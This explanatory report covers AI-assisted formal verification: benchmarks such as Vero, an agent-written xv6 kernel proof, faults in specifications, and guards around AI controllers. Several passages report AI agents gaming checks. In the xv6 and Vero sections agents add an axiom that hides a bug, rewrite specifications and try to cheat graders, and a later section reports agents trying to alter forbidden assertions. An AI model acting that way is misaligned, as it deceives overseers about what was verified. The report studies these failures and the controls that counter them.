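They report that this proved all 4,257 theorems in the core of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. It also proved all 318 theorems in a library where earlier AI systems had proved about one in eight. But experts had already worked out what to prove and in what order, which is a large part of the difficulty. Iris's own proofs have also been public for years, so the model may have seen many of them in training. Another 72 theorems came from an unfinished translation of Iris into Lean. These are somewhat better evidence because nobody had yet translated them, though the Rocq originals were available to learn from.

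Proving a whole project correct is harder than proving a list of theorems, because a change to one function can break proofs elsewhere. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 Lean projects adapted from real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. In one version of the task, the agent had to write both the programs and the proofs, and in the other it was given working programs and had to prove them correct. It had 90 minutes per project, and a project counted as solved only if the agent proved every specification in it.

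| Model and reasoning effort | Projects completed, programs and proofs | Projects completed, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, extra high | 2 | 2 |

More effort alone raised GPT-5.5's completed projects from 2 to 27, and the two Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The table is therefore better evidence of what was possible in 90 minutes in mid-2026 than of any lasting limit.

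At its best setting, GPT-5.5 proved 87 per cent of the individual specifications when it wrote both the programs and the proofs, but it left 16 projects unfinished. There were ten projects that no model completed in either version. The unproved specifications tended to depend on a few shared invariants that the agent had never found. In completed projects, helper theorems typically made up over 70 per cent of the proof text, and nearly all of those projects used at least one helper for more than one specification.

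Ye and colleagues also found five cases in which an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. For a flight computer, the specification would have to include a time limit, and someone would have to establish separately that the code meets it.

### When nobody supplies the specification

Software work usually starts from a description in ordinary language. Ma and colleagues took 500 reported problems in public Python projects and used AI agents to write a formal specification for each, and a fix that provably met it. They then tested how well Claude Opus 4.8 fixed the problems with and without that help.

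Working alone, the model produced fixes that passed the projects' hidden tests on 425 of the 500 problems (85 per cent). AI auditors then looked for inputs on which each fix behaved differently from the fix the developers had adopted, and found one for 134 of the 425, almost a third. Some of these differences may be harmless, since a bug report does not always specify the correct behaviour.

When Claude Opus 4.8 had to write its own formal specification and verify its fix against it, the share of fixes that passed the tests stayed between 84 and 86 per cent. When Ma and colleagues supplied a correct specification, the share rose to between 94 and 96 per cent. Telling the model only which functions to change raised it to 88 per cent, so that information accounts for part of the gain. The model could therefore write the proofs but often couldn't say precisely what to prove. Only 56 per cent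 of its specifications passed an audit, and most of the failures covered only part of the required behaviour.

These proofs also give weaker assurance than those in Vero. The verifier checks a version of the fix rewritten for its own use, and AI judges decide whether that version matches the Python code that would run. The proofs also rely on assumptions about functions that the fix calls but doesn't change, which Ma and colleagues tested by running those functions on many inputs. To confirm such a result without relying on AI, people would have to compare the two versions of the fix themselves.

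### Verifying code in an ordinary language

Makers of safety-critical products mostly write in languages such as C and Java, and few of them have staff who can use a proof assistant. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline called FORGE for these manufacturers. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a controller in Java from a list of requirements, and conventional software extracts a mathematical model of the controller from the code. Three tools then check the model. Dafny checks individual functions against their preconditions and postconditions. FDR4 searches the possible sequences of events for a state in which the controller can't respond to anything. Isabelle checks properties of the controller's modes and the transitions between them. If any of the tools finds a fault, FORGE translates it into an instruction to correct particular lines of Java, and Claude tries again.

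Wei and colleagues ran FORGE on three controllers that other groups had designed: one for a small ground robot, one for a robot that searches for chemical leaks, and an underwater vehicle's safety controller, which takes over to avoid collisions. The programs were short, between 221 and 618 lines. All 15 runs passed every check after two or three rounds. None of the 30 single attempts without feedback passed them all.

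The first drafts were less dangerous than that contrast suggests. All ten single attempts at the chemical detector failed because the Java didn't compile, which ordinary tools would have caught. All ten for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word in the verification tools. Other faults were real gaps in the design, and sometimes only one tool detected them. For example, the chemical detector had a final mode with no operations. Dafny and FDR4 accepted it, but Isabelle couldn't complete its proof until the model added an operation.

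A check can pass without proving anything about the program. An early version of FORGE sometimes generated the property "true", which holds for any program, and the tools accepted it. Wei and colleagues strengthened the properties and added a separate check that rejects empty ones. Without these changes, the first attempts would have counted as immediate successes.

FORGE's results are about the extracted model, so they apply to the Java code only if the extraction is correct. Under DO-178C, a developer who relied on the extraction software in place of other checks would have to qualify that software. Wei and colleagues present the results as a step towards the evidence that regulators require, which seems fair for programs of this size. They also see an advantage in developers never having to read the formal models. That makes the method easier to adopt, but somebody has to read the properties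 to know what the tools have established.

### An operating-system kernel in 102 days

xv6 is a small operating system that MIT uses for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, fewer than seL4, but it does more. It runs on several processor cores at once, accepts interrupts while it is working, and contains a file system that has to survive power cuts. The seL4 proof covers a single core, with interrupts at only a few points, and leaves out devices that write directly to memory. Nobody designed xv6 to be easy to verify, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little in it apart from fixing bugs.

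Their main theorem limits what the computer may print on its console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the only permitted reply is "hello world" or one of several listed errors, such as running out of memory. For this to hold, the kernel has to load the right program, keep it apart from others, manage memory and interrupts correctly, and find its files intact after a restart. The theorem also covers several other commands and their combinations. Users may also run an unverified program in a restricted mode, where it can print anything until the next restart but cannot damage the kernel.

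The theorem limits what the system may do but doesn't guarantee that it will do anything. A kernel that froze immediately would satisfy it, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it prints the reply. For a flight computer, a theorem of this kind would rule out wrong commands to the elevators but not a failure to send any. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program reading another's data.

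The proof is about the kernel's machine code, the bytes that the processor actually runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. At one point xv6 divides by 360 a number that is always a multiple of 360. The compiler avoids division, which is slow. It shifts the number three binary places to the right, which divides it by 8, and multiplies the result by a constant *M*, chosen so that

45 × *M* = 1 + a multiple of 2⁶⁴

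The processor keeps only the last 64 binary digits of a product, so multiplying 45*k* by *M* leaves just *k*. The number has then been divided by 8 and by 45, and therefore by 360. The proof had to show that this trick and everything else the compiler did were correct.

Several cores working at once are a bigger problem. If two cores add one to the same counter, both may read 5 and both may write 6, so one addition is lost. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which only one core can hold at a time. The proof uses concurrent separation logic, in which each part of a proof must own the memory it touches. While the lock is free, it owns the counter. A core that takes the lock also takes ownership of the counter, and must give it back when it releases the lock. The proof about the addition can then ignore the other cores, because none of them can own the counter.

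This bookkeeping also exposes bugs. In one place, xv6 held the wrong lock while changing a record of which process had started another, and the proof failed because the code didn't own that record. The project found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that could crash the kernel.

The result is 1.6 million lines of Rocq, of which AI agents wrote about 1.27 million and conventional tools generated the rest. The agents wrote roughly 190 lines for every line of the kernel, whereas the ratio for seL4 was about 23. The ratio is higher partly because machine code involves much more detail. The agents ran for at least 2,153 hours. Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented servers or the two researchers' time.

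Even if both researchers worked every day, 102 days comes to little more than half a person-year, compared with about 20 person-years for seL4. The two projects proved different things. The xv6 work also built on Iris and an existing formal description of the processor, while the seL4 team had to develop many of its methods as it went. But these differences alone don't explain such a large saving.

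Kaashoek and Zeldovich were leading experts in this kind of work, and they directed it closely. They typed about 60 prompts a day. Most were short requests to finish a particular proof, but in the long ones they chose the concepts the proofs should use, which the agents did badly. In the file system, for example, the agents described everything in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and their specifications became too unwieldy to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them reason about files and directories instead, and the agents could then finish.

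On several tasks, an agent spent days adding theorems and special cases without getting closer to the goal. Kaashoek and Zeldovich attributed this to not fully understanding the problem themselves. They discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal, and three of the tasks took three attempts. When an agent got stuck redesigning one part of the file system, they had two other agents criticise its plan. After about ten rounds of criticism over a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in two hours.

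### If nobody reads the proof

Nobody has read most of those 1.27 million lines, but people don't need to read them to know that the proof is valid, because Rocq checks it. Rebuilding and checking everything takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, and Rocq is far less likely than a tired reviewer to miss a bad step. Most of the internal specifications also need little review, because the proof of the final theorem will fail if two of them don't fit together or if one is too weak for the parts that depend on it.

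People do have to read the final theorem and the definitions it depends on, which come to 4,627 lines, less than half a per cent of what the agents wrote. The theorem also depends on the processor description, which is another 21,000 lines. People also have to trust Rocq's core checker and the programs that import the processor description and the kernel's bytes into Rocq. A small team of specialists could examine all of this, but it would take weeks.

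The processor description wrongly allowed one core to restore a memory mapping that another core had just deleted, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed only because a proof failed. Their own descriptions of the other hardware had errors too. They used 77 short test programs to compare the whole hardware model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, their disk model carried out requests in the order they arrived, while the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them. A proof based on the old model would have been valid but would not have covered the emulator's behavior. They corrected the model and repaired the proofs.

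A more worrying mistake was in a theorem. Late in the project, Rocq had accepted a proof that the file system survives crashes. But the theorem assumed that the computer started each time with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it proved nothing about files after a crash. An agent had recorded this in a long project document that neither researcher had read in full. They found out only when they asked an agent to archive the documents of completed projects and it replied that this one wasn't complete.

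Agents also sometimes got past an obstacle by changing the task. While working on a function that allocates files, one agent altered the kernel's code and added an axiom that hid a bug. An axiom is a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. Early in the project, agents rewrote specifications to make them easier to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich responded by putting specifications and proofs in separate files, to make clear which files agents should not change. Their automatic build also lists every axiom the final theorem depends on. The organisers of Vero took similar precautions. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 left unsolved, their grader rejected 14 per cent because the agent had tried to cheat. A team that doesn't read its proofs needs controls like these, which agents must not be able to alter.

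The core checker could also have a bug that lets through a false proof, and an AI that makes thousands of attempts has many chances to trigger it. A second checker reduces that risk. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent translate the whole development into Lean, which took much less supervision than the original work. The Lean version depends on the same description of the processor and the same theorem, so it offers no protection if either is wrong.

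Proofs are also easier to replace when people don't have to understand them. Any change to xv6 moves code around in memory and breaks many of the proofs, which would discourage most human proof-writers. The researchers updated the kernel 26 times. In the 25 cases they could measure, an agent typically needed 35 minutes and two prompts to repair the proofs. The longest repair took 12 hours, after a change that added a new check to the code, which also changed the specification.

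## Who checks that the specification says the right thing?

A proof checker can compare a program with its specification, but not with what people wanted. Suppose a control room needs a routine that sorts alarms by urgency, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. A routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The proof would be valid, but operators would see no alarms. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also uses sorting to make this point.

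The usual repair is to require each alarm to appear in the output exactly as many times as in the input. Requiring only that both lists contain the same kinds of alarm would allow the routine to turn three identical pump alarms into one.

This rules out the empty list, but the specification could still be missing other conditions. It lets two equally urgent alarms come out in either order, although the operators may need to see the older one first. A routine that takes an hour to sort ten alarms also passes. Nothing in the specification shows whether its conditions are complete. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) argues that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct, because the intent exists only in the user's head.

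### Four kinds of fault

A specification that lets through bad programs is too weak, but there are other ways for a valid proof to mislead.

| Fault | Example with the alarms | Why the proof still succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | The output must be in order but may leave alarms out | Bad programs meet the conditions as well as good ones |
| Contradictory | One precondition allows at most 100 alarms and another requires more than 100 | No input meets both, so every program is correct on all permitted inputs |
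| Wrong about the environment | The specification assumes urgencies from 1 to 5, but a failed sensor sends 0 | The proof covers only inputs that fit the assumption |
| Silent on a hazard | More alarms arrive than the screen can show | The sorting is correct, and the danger is in something the specification leaves out |

Contradictory preconditions are the easiest of these to detect, since finding one input that meets them all rules out a contradiction. A missing hazard is the hardest because nothing in the formal text mentions it. The xv6 theorem was wrong about the environment because it assumed a fresh disk at every start.

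Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained why the environment matters so much in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). A requirement is about the world, while a program controls only its own outputs. Facts about the world have to connect the two:

*S*, *K* ⊢ *R*

*S* is the specification, *K* is knowledge about the world, *R* is the requirement, and ⊢ means that *R* follows from *S* and *K* together.

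A simplified account of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can go wrong. *R* is that the software pushes the nose down only when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. *S* is that it does so only when the sensor reading is above a limit. *K* is that the reading is above the limit only when the angle is too steep. *R* follows from *S* and *K*, but *K* was false when the sensor failed, so software that met *S* would still have pushed the nose down.

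Proving the code correct against *S* therefore doesn't show that *K* is true, or that *S* and *K* are enough to give *R*. Engineers can write *K* as mathematics, which they call a world model, but somebody still has to compare it with the world.

### Where the bugs in verified systems were

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three distributed systems that came with machine-checked proofs, for *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even when messages go missing or machines crash. The protocols for this are notoriously hard to implement.

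They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in or around the thin layer of code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. One server assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when a request arrived in pieces, as requests often do. Another system assumed that messages arrive reliably and only once, but it used a network protocol that can lose or repeat them, so a repeated message could overwrite new data with old. In Zave and Jackson's terms, *K* was false. Nine of the eleven bugs could make a server crash or hang.

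Three more bugs were in the verification tools. One made a build tool report success for any program if the prover crashed.

The last two were in specifications. The specification of IronFleet, a system from Microsoft Research, did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server did so anyway, so nobody using it would have noticed. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that removes repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. If the requests were payments, such a server could charge a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not count it as a bug because, unlike Fonseca and colleagues, they did not take the guarantee to mean that each request would be carried out exactly once.

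Four widely used systems without proofs had 12 confirmed protocol bugs in one year of reports. Those systems are much larger and have many more users, so the totals are not comparable. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the systems with proofs after eight months of looking suggests that the proofs prevented such bugs, and that the remaining risk was in the assumptions they relied on. The sample is small, and specialists wrote these specifications by hand.

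### How faithfully does AI translate a request?

Lahiri uses "intent formalization" to mean automatically turning what a user informally wants into specifications a machine can check. One difficulty is that ordinary language can be ambiguous. "Remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A model has to choose one meaning, and the proof will succeed even if the user meant the other.

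AI can do very well at writing specifications for short, clearly worded problems. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes LeetProof, a system that wrote Lean specifications for 189 programming problems. By its developers' count, 97.4 per cent of the specifications matched the intent of the problem description. Of the 189, 150 were logically equivalent to specifications that people had prepared, and three were inconsistent with the problem.

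The results are much worse when the model also sees a program that may be wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write specifications for checking contestants' C programs. The models saw the contest problem descriptions and the programs, but were not told which programs were correct. A faithful specification should make verification of a faulty program fail for the right reason, but each model's specifications did this for only about a quarter of the 903 faulty programs.

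Most of the other specifications did no direct harm, because they contained syntax errors or rejected the faulty program for some other reason. The dangerous outcome, in which a faulty program passes, happened 33 times with GPT-5.5, 69 times with DeepSeek-v4-pro and 83 times with GPT-5.4-mini. In 111 of these 185 cases, the model had copied the program's mistaken behaviour into the specification, and in the other 74 the specification was too weak. Wang and colleagues sorted the cases by running tests, which agreed only moderately with human judgement. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the scores.

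Even with correct programs, verification succeeded more often when the model was given only the code (23 per cent) than when it was also given the requirement (18 per cent). In one problem, the program must count the cells in a growing diamond, where each diamond is defined from the one before. The program uses the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition. The verifier proved it at once, but the proof showed only that the program computes that formula. When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, it wrote out the step-by-step definition. A proof of this specification would have been more informative, because it would have shown that the formula matches the definition, but the verifier could not finish it.

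Even people make many mistakes when they translate mathematical problems into formal statements. *ReForm* (2025) reports that experts found errors of meaning in 16.4 per cent of the human-written statements in one standard collection and 38.5 per cent in another. AI judges can miss such errors. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), an AI judge marked 97 per cent of a translation model's output as correct, while human reviewers put the figure at 66 per cent.

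Accuracy also depends on how difficult the problem is. *MathForm* (2026) reports that human experts passed 77 per cent of its model's translations on an easier set of problems and 42 per cent on a harder one. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested eight models at locating the exact phrases where a formal statement departs from its source. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it still found every defect in only 4.5 per cent of the statements that had two or more. Engineering requirements are usually less precise than mathematical problems, so there is little reason to expect them to be easier.

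### Why gaps matter more when AI writes the code

A gap in a specification often does no harm when the programmer is also trying to write a program that does its job. A programmer asked to sort alarms would not return an empty list just because the specification allowed it, and IronFleet's programmers removed repeated requests even though the specification didn't require it.

An AI that keeps revising its work until a checker accepts it is more likely to end up using a gap between the specification and what people intended, and training can strengthen this tendency. Amster and colleagues cite AlphaVerus, a system for generating verified code. Its developers added a step that tries to meet each specification with a trivial program, because a model rewarded for verified code otherwise learns to weaken the specification.

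A high acceptance rate can therefore be misleading. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examined a system in which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs for a standard set of short coding problems. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of them, but only 1.9 per cent had a proof obligation tied to a property defined in the specification. The 1.9 per cent figure measures the form of the proofs rather than their meaning, so some of the other programs may still have had useful proofs, but the acceptance rate doesn't show how many.

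The same problem affects tests of AI itself. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The scoring rule alone changed the result more than twentyfold. An engineer who counts only whether the checker accepted a program is similarly unsure what the AI has achieved.

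Agents may also try to change the check itself. In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026) told agents to prepare existing C code for verification and found that they sometimes tried to change the developers' assertions, which was forbidden. Locking the files prevents this, but it doesn't fix gaps in the specification.

### Ways to audit a specification

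Finding two programs that both meet a specification but behave differently can show that the specification is too weak. For the alarms, one program could sort the list and the other return an empty list. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes a tool that searches for such pairs. Anyone can verify both programs with Dafny and run them on the same input, so nobody has to trust the tool that found them. If the tool instead proves that no such pair exists, the specification allows only one behaviour. That behaviour could still be wrong, since a specification that puts the least urgent alarm first would pass.

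People have to decide which behaviour they want, and examples seem to help. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, looks for inputs for which several AI-written programs give different outputs, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. If the task is to find the elements that two lists share, it might ask whether the lists (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 3) should give (2, 2). In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. This is encouraging, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems.

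In mutation testing, engineers deliberately break the program they have instead of looking for two different programs. If the broken program still verifies, the specification is missing something. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables random parts of a program, and it rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification. This took an average of 18, 377 or 8,015 attempts, depending on which function they chose. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) proposes automatically running such tests on every change, and proving that at least one input meets the preconditions, before a person looks at the change.

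Lahiri describes a version of mutation testing that needs no program. It alters the outputs of examples known to be correct and measures how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects. This exposed a fault in a specification that expert reviewers had rated as strong, for finding the common elements of two lists. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists but did not require every shared element to appear in the result, so an empty list satisfied it. Mutation is less useful for finding a hazard that the specification omits. If neither the program nor the examples deal with a flood of alarms, for instance, altering them will not reveal that the specification omits it too.

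Someone other than the original author can write **a second specification**, a separate statement of what the program should do, often as a set of test cases. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) tried this with AI-written specifications for 110 Dafny programs. The test cases consistently exposed postconditions that were too weak, even when the program had passed verification.

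A second specification is a better check on the first when it is written independently. Hickey suggests having a separate AI agent write test cases from the original request, but different models often make the same mistakes, so both agents may misread the request in the same way. Fonseca and colleagues recommend having developers who did not write the specification build the checks.

The real code can also serve as the second description. Shanmuganathan and colleagues had an agent model the functions a piece of software depends on, and used a verifier to check that each model allowed everything the real function could do. With these models, the verifier found all three past bugs they tried, in two widely used C projects. The method needs the code of those functions, so it cannot check an assumption about a sensor or a pilot.

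Amster and colleagues' tool checks a formal specification by translating it back into English. One AI model writes the translation without seeing the original requirement, so it can't use the requirement to fill gaps in the specification. A second model then compares the translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the translation described a list without its last element, and the second model detected the difference.

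They tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. In all 182 mismatched Dafny pairs, the program had still passed verification. The tool scored between 88 and 93 per cent across four formal languages, where the score is the average of the share of faithful statements it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. A single model that saw both texts and had the same guidance scored between 83 and 89 per cent. When they used a stronger model as the judge, a variant of the tool beat that model alone by at most one point, so the advantage may disappear as models improve. Although the statements were short and most faults came from simple edits, such as reversing a statement's meaning, the tool still accepted about one in 18 of the faulty Dafny pairs.

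**Expert review.** Reading specifications carefully finds faults. Amster and colleagues report that the vericoding benchmark team reviewed its own specifications and found that roughly one in ten were too weak and another one in six did not match the original task well. But experts in logic also wrote many of the faulty mathematical statements and approved the specification that an empty list satisfied.

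Checking *K* and looking for missing hazards require a different kind of expertise. An operator who has worked through a plant failure may know that hundreds of alarms can arrive within a minute, and that the screen shows only the top of the list. Such people can start from the hazard analysis and ask, for each hazard, which condition in the specification deals with it. The studies of short programs and mathematical statements do not measure how often such reviews succeed.

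Hickey wants people to stop reading code altogether and review only specifications, and estimates that this would cut their reviewing by more than 90 per cent. But they would then have no reason to ask about a limit that nobody thought to put in the specification. An engineer who reads the alarm code, for example, might notice that it keeps only the first 100 entries and ask what happens to the rest.

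## Can mathematical guarantees reach control systems in the physical world?

A proof that a controller keeps an aircraft level or a power grid running has to describe the aircraft or the grid, including gusts, breakdowns and whatever people might do, whereas a proof that a program sorts alarms correctly is mostly about the program. For physical systems, *K*, the knowledge about the world that connects a specification to a requirement, therefore becomes a large part of the mathematics.

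The most ambitious plan for such proofs is "guaranteed safe AI", which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The plan has three components. A world model describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

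For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model would cover the road, the weather, the passengers and other traffic. The car would also monitor whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, with a shorter specification that relies on weaker assumptions.

The AI can remain a black box because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI was built. The method works both for an ordinary controller that an AI designed and for a neural network that acts as the controller.

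Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. Near the bottom is a simulator that learned from data and can't be inspected. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models that provably follow from the laws of physics rank higher still. Engineers can write a good model by hand when they know or control the surroundings, as they do for some aircraft controllers. For human users, economies or ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI may have to build the model. The guarantee would depend on that model being accurate, so people would have to audit the model before relying on the guarantee.

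### A certificate that a controller settles

Suppose an AI has designed an altitude-hold controller. Let *x* be the height error in metres and *v* the climb rate in metres per second. The controller sets the vertical acceleration to −*x* − *v*, which pushes the aircraft towards the right height and damps its motion. A simulation can show that the aircraft settles from one starting point, but the engineers need to know that it settles from all of them.

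A Lyapunov function can show this. It is a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling until the system reaches the target. One that works here is

*V* = 2*x*² + (*x* + *v*)² + *v*²

A sum of squares is never negative, and this one is zero only when *x* and *v* are both zero. To find how fast *V* changes, use the facts that *x* changes at the rate *v* and *v* changes at the rate −*x* − *v*. The terms containing *xv* cancel, which leaves

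rate of change of *V* = −2*x*² − 2*v*²

This is negative everywhere except at the target, so the aircraft must settle there. *V* also limits how far the aircraft can stray on the way. If the aircraft starts 10 metres too low and is not climbing, *V* starts at 300. Because *V* can't rise above 300 and is never less than 2*x*², the error can never exceed 12.3 metres.

Finding a suitable *V* can be very hard, but checking this one takes a few lines of algebra. The result assumes that the aircraft accelerates exactly as the controller commands. A real aircraft responds with a delay and has a maximum acceleration, so a useful proof would have to account for both the delay and the limit.

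### When chance plays a part

No controller can guarantee that a grid will never run short of power, but a certificate can establish an upper limit on the chance that it will. In a simple invented model, a grid has some spare generators. Every hour, either a spare breaks down or a broken one returns to service, and a return is ten times as likely as a breakdown. Harm occurs if the grid has no spares left.

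Let *k* be the number of spares and let *V* = 1/10ᵏ. With two spares *V* is 0.01, and with none it is 1. In the next hour there is 1 chance in 11 that the grid drops to one spare, where *V* is 0.1, and there are 10 chances in 11 that it rises to three, where *V* is 0.001. The average is

(1/11) × 0.1 + (10/11) × 0.001 = 0.01

So *V* stays the same on average, and the same calculation works from any other number of spares.

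Suppose the grid starts with two spares, and the clock stops if the grid ever runs out. The average of *V* is still 0.01 after any length of time. If *p* is the chance that the grid has run out by then, those cases contribute *p* × 1 to the average. The other cases can't lower the average, because *V* is never negative, so *p* is at most 0.01. This bound holds for any length of time, so the chance of ever running out is at most 1 per cent.

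The argument works for any non-negative quantity that never rises on average (a supermartingale), starts at 0.01 and must reach 1 before harm can occur. To check the guarantee, an engineer only has to confirm these properties, not simulate years of operation.

### Training a network to find the certificate

Most real systems are too complicated for anyone to guess a formula for *V*. Researchers therefore train a neural network to act as *V*, in a loop with a conventional checker:

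1. The network takes a state of the system, such as a height error and a climb rate, and outputs a value for *V*.
2. Training adjusts the network wherever a sample of states breaks a condition, for example where *V* rises on average or is below 1 in a harmful state.
3. The checker tries to show that the conditions hold in every state, including those between the samples.
4. If it finds a state where they fail, that state goes into the next round of training.

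Only the checker, the world model and the specification have to be right. Ammann says this makes neural certificates attractive, because AI does the hard work of searching while the checker stays small.

Covering every state is the difficult part. One way is to divide the possible states into small boxes and calculate a limit on how much *V* could rise anywhere inside each box. A pendulum has two variables, its angle and its speed, so 100 divisions of each give 10,000 boxes. A drone has twelve, for its position, its orientation and the rates at which they change. The same divisions give 10²⁴ boxes, and a computer that checked a billion boxes a second would need about 30 million years. Better methods use large boxes where the conditions hold easily and small ones only where they are close to failing, but the number of boxes can still grow very quickly with each extra variable.

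Researchers have mostly demonstrated neural certificates on small systems such as pendulums and simple robots, whereas a national grid has thousands of variables. Dalrymple's 2024 plan for a research programme on these methods included a learned controller for a complex, important system, with verified limits on the chance of harm and better performance than uncertified controllers. No one had yet demonstrated this, even in simulation. Ammann's 2026 case for neural certificates is also a bet that training will succeed on systems where writing a certificate by hand is hopeless.

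When a full proof isn't feasible, the verifier could estimate the chance of harm from well-chosen samples. Many sampling methods are guaranteed to give the right answer only if they run forever. For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues want at least a method that shows how much it has left uncovered when it stops.

### A simple guard for a complicated controller

Engineers can avoid verifying a complicated controller by verifying a simpler system that overrules it. Suppose an AI has designed a train controller that saves energy and keeps to the timetable, but nobody can prove much about it. Once a second, a separate guard uses the train's speed and position to calculate whether the train could accelerate as hard as possible for one more second and still stop before the next red signal. If not, the guard hands control to a backup that applies full braking.

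Say the train is travelling at 20 metres per second, can gain at most 0.5 metres per second every second, and loses 1 metre per second every second under full braking. In the next second it could travel 20.25 metres and reach 20.5 metres per second. It would then need 20.5²/2, or about 210 metres, to stop. The guard must therefore take over if the signal is less than about 230 metres away.

The proof uses the same reasoning as a loop invariant. If the train can stop in time now and the guard allows one more second, the guard's test ensures that the train can still stop in time at the next check. This holds whatever the AI's controller does, so the trusted base excludes that controller but includes the guard, the backup, the sensors and the figures for acceleration and braking.

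Bloomfield and Rushby would add this kind of guard to a neural network that controls an aircraft's elevators. Their *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) extends the idea to a hierarchy of simpler systems around the AI, some of them conventional and highly assured, so that safety depends as little as possible on the AI. A guard is most useful where checking a result is simpler than constructing it. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby urge engineers to aim for the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

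The argument is strongest when a neural network runs in the finished product. If the AI has only written conventional code for the controller, people can analyse that code, and the guard mainly saves them work. The guard also reduces performance somewhat, because it will sometimes brake when the AI's controller would have stopped the train anyway.

The train is a favourable case because it can stop. An aircraft in flight has no such simple safe state, so its backup must be able to fly and land. The train's guard also needs only a position, a speed and the signal's location. A guard that protects pedestrians has to know where they are, and the system that detects them is usually a neural network. If that system misses someone, even a perfect guard won't brake for them. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, argue that nobody can assure the accuracy of a world model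 built by learned perception.

### How ARIA's programme changed course

Dalrymple also founded Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme that Ammann now directs. The original plan, published in February 2024, centred on what Dalrymple called a gatekeeper. Frontier AI (the most capable general models) would help experts write a world model and a specification, and would search for proofs. Another AI system would learn to do the task in a way that those proofs could cover, and the gatekeeper would let it act only within its verified limits.

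The programme was to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain where full use would be worth billions of pounds. The candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and optimising clinical trials. Dalrymple also hoped a successful demonstration might persuade governments and companies that it was practical to use powerful AI only behind such safeguards.

ARIA had set aside £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, but cancelled the award late in the selection process. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than expected. A dedicated team seemed less valuable because general models would probably soon have the necessary skills, and Dalrymple had thought it more likely than not that ARIA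 would choose no applicant. The £18 million went to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for applications in the physical world. The gatekeeper was supposed to be a much less risky way to use powerful AI than an ordinary chat service. ARIA had thought developers might not make high-risk models openly available, but concluded that events had proved this wrong. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

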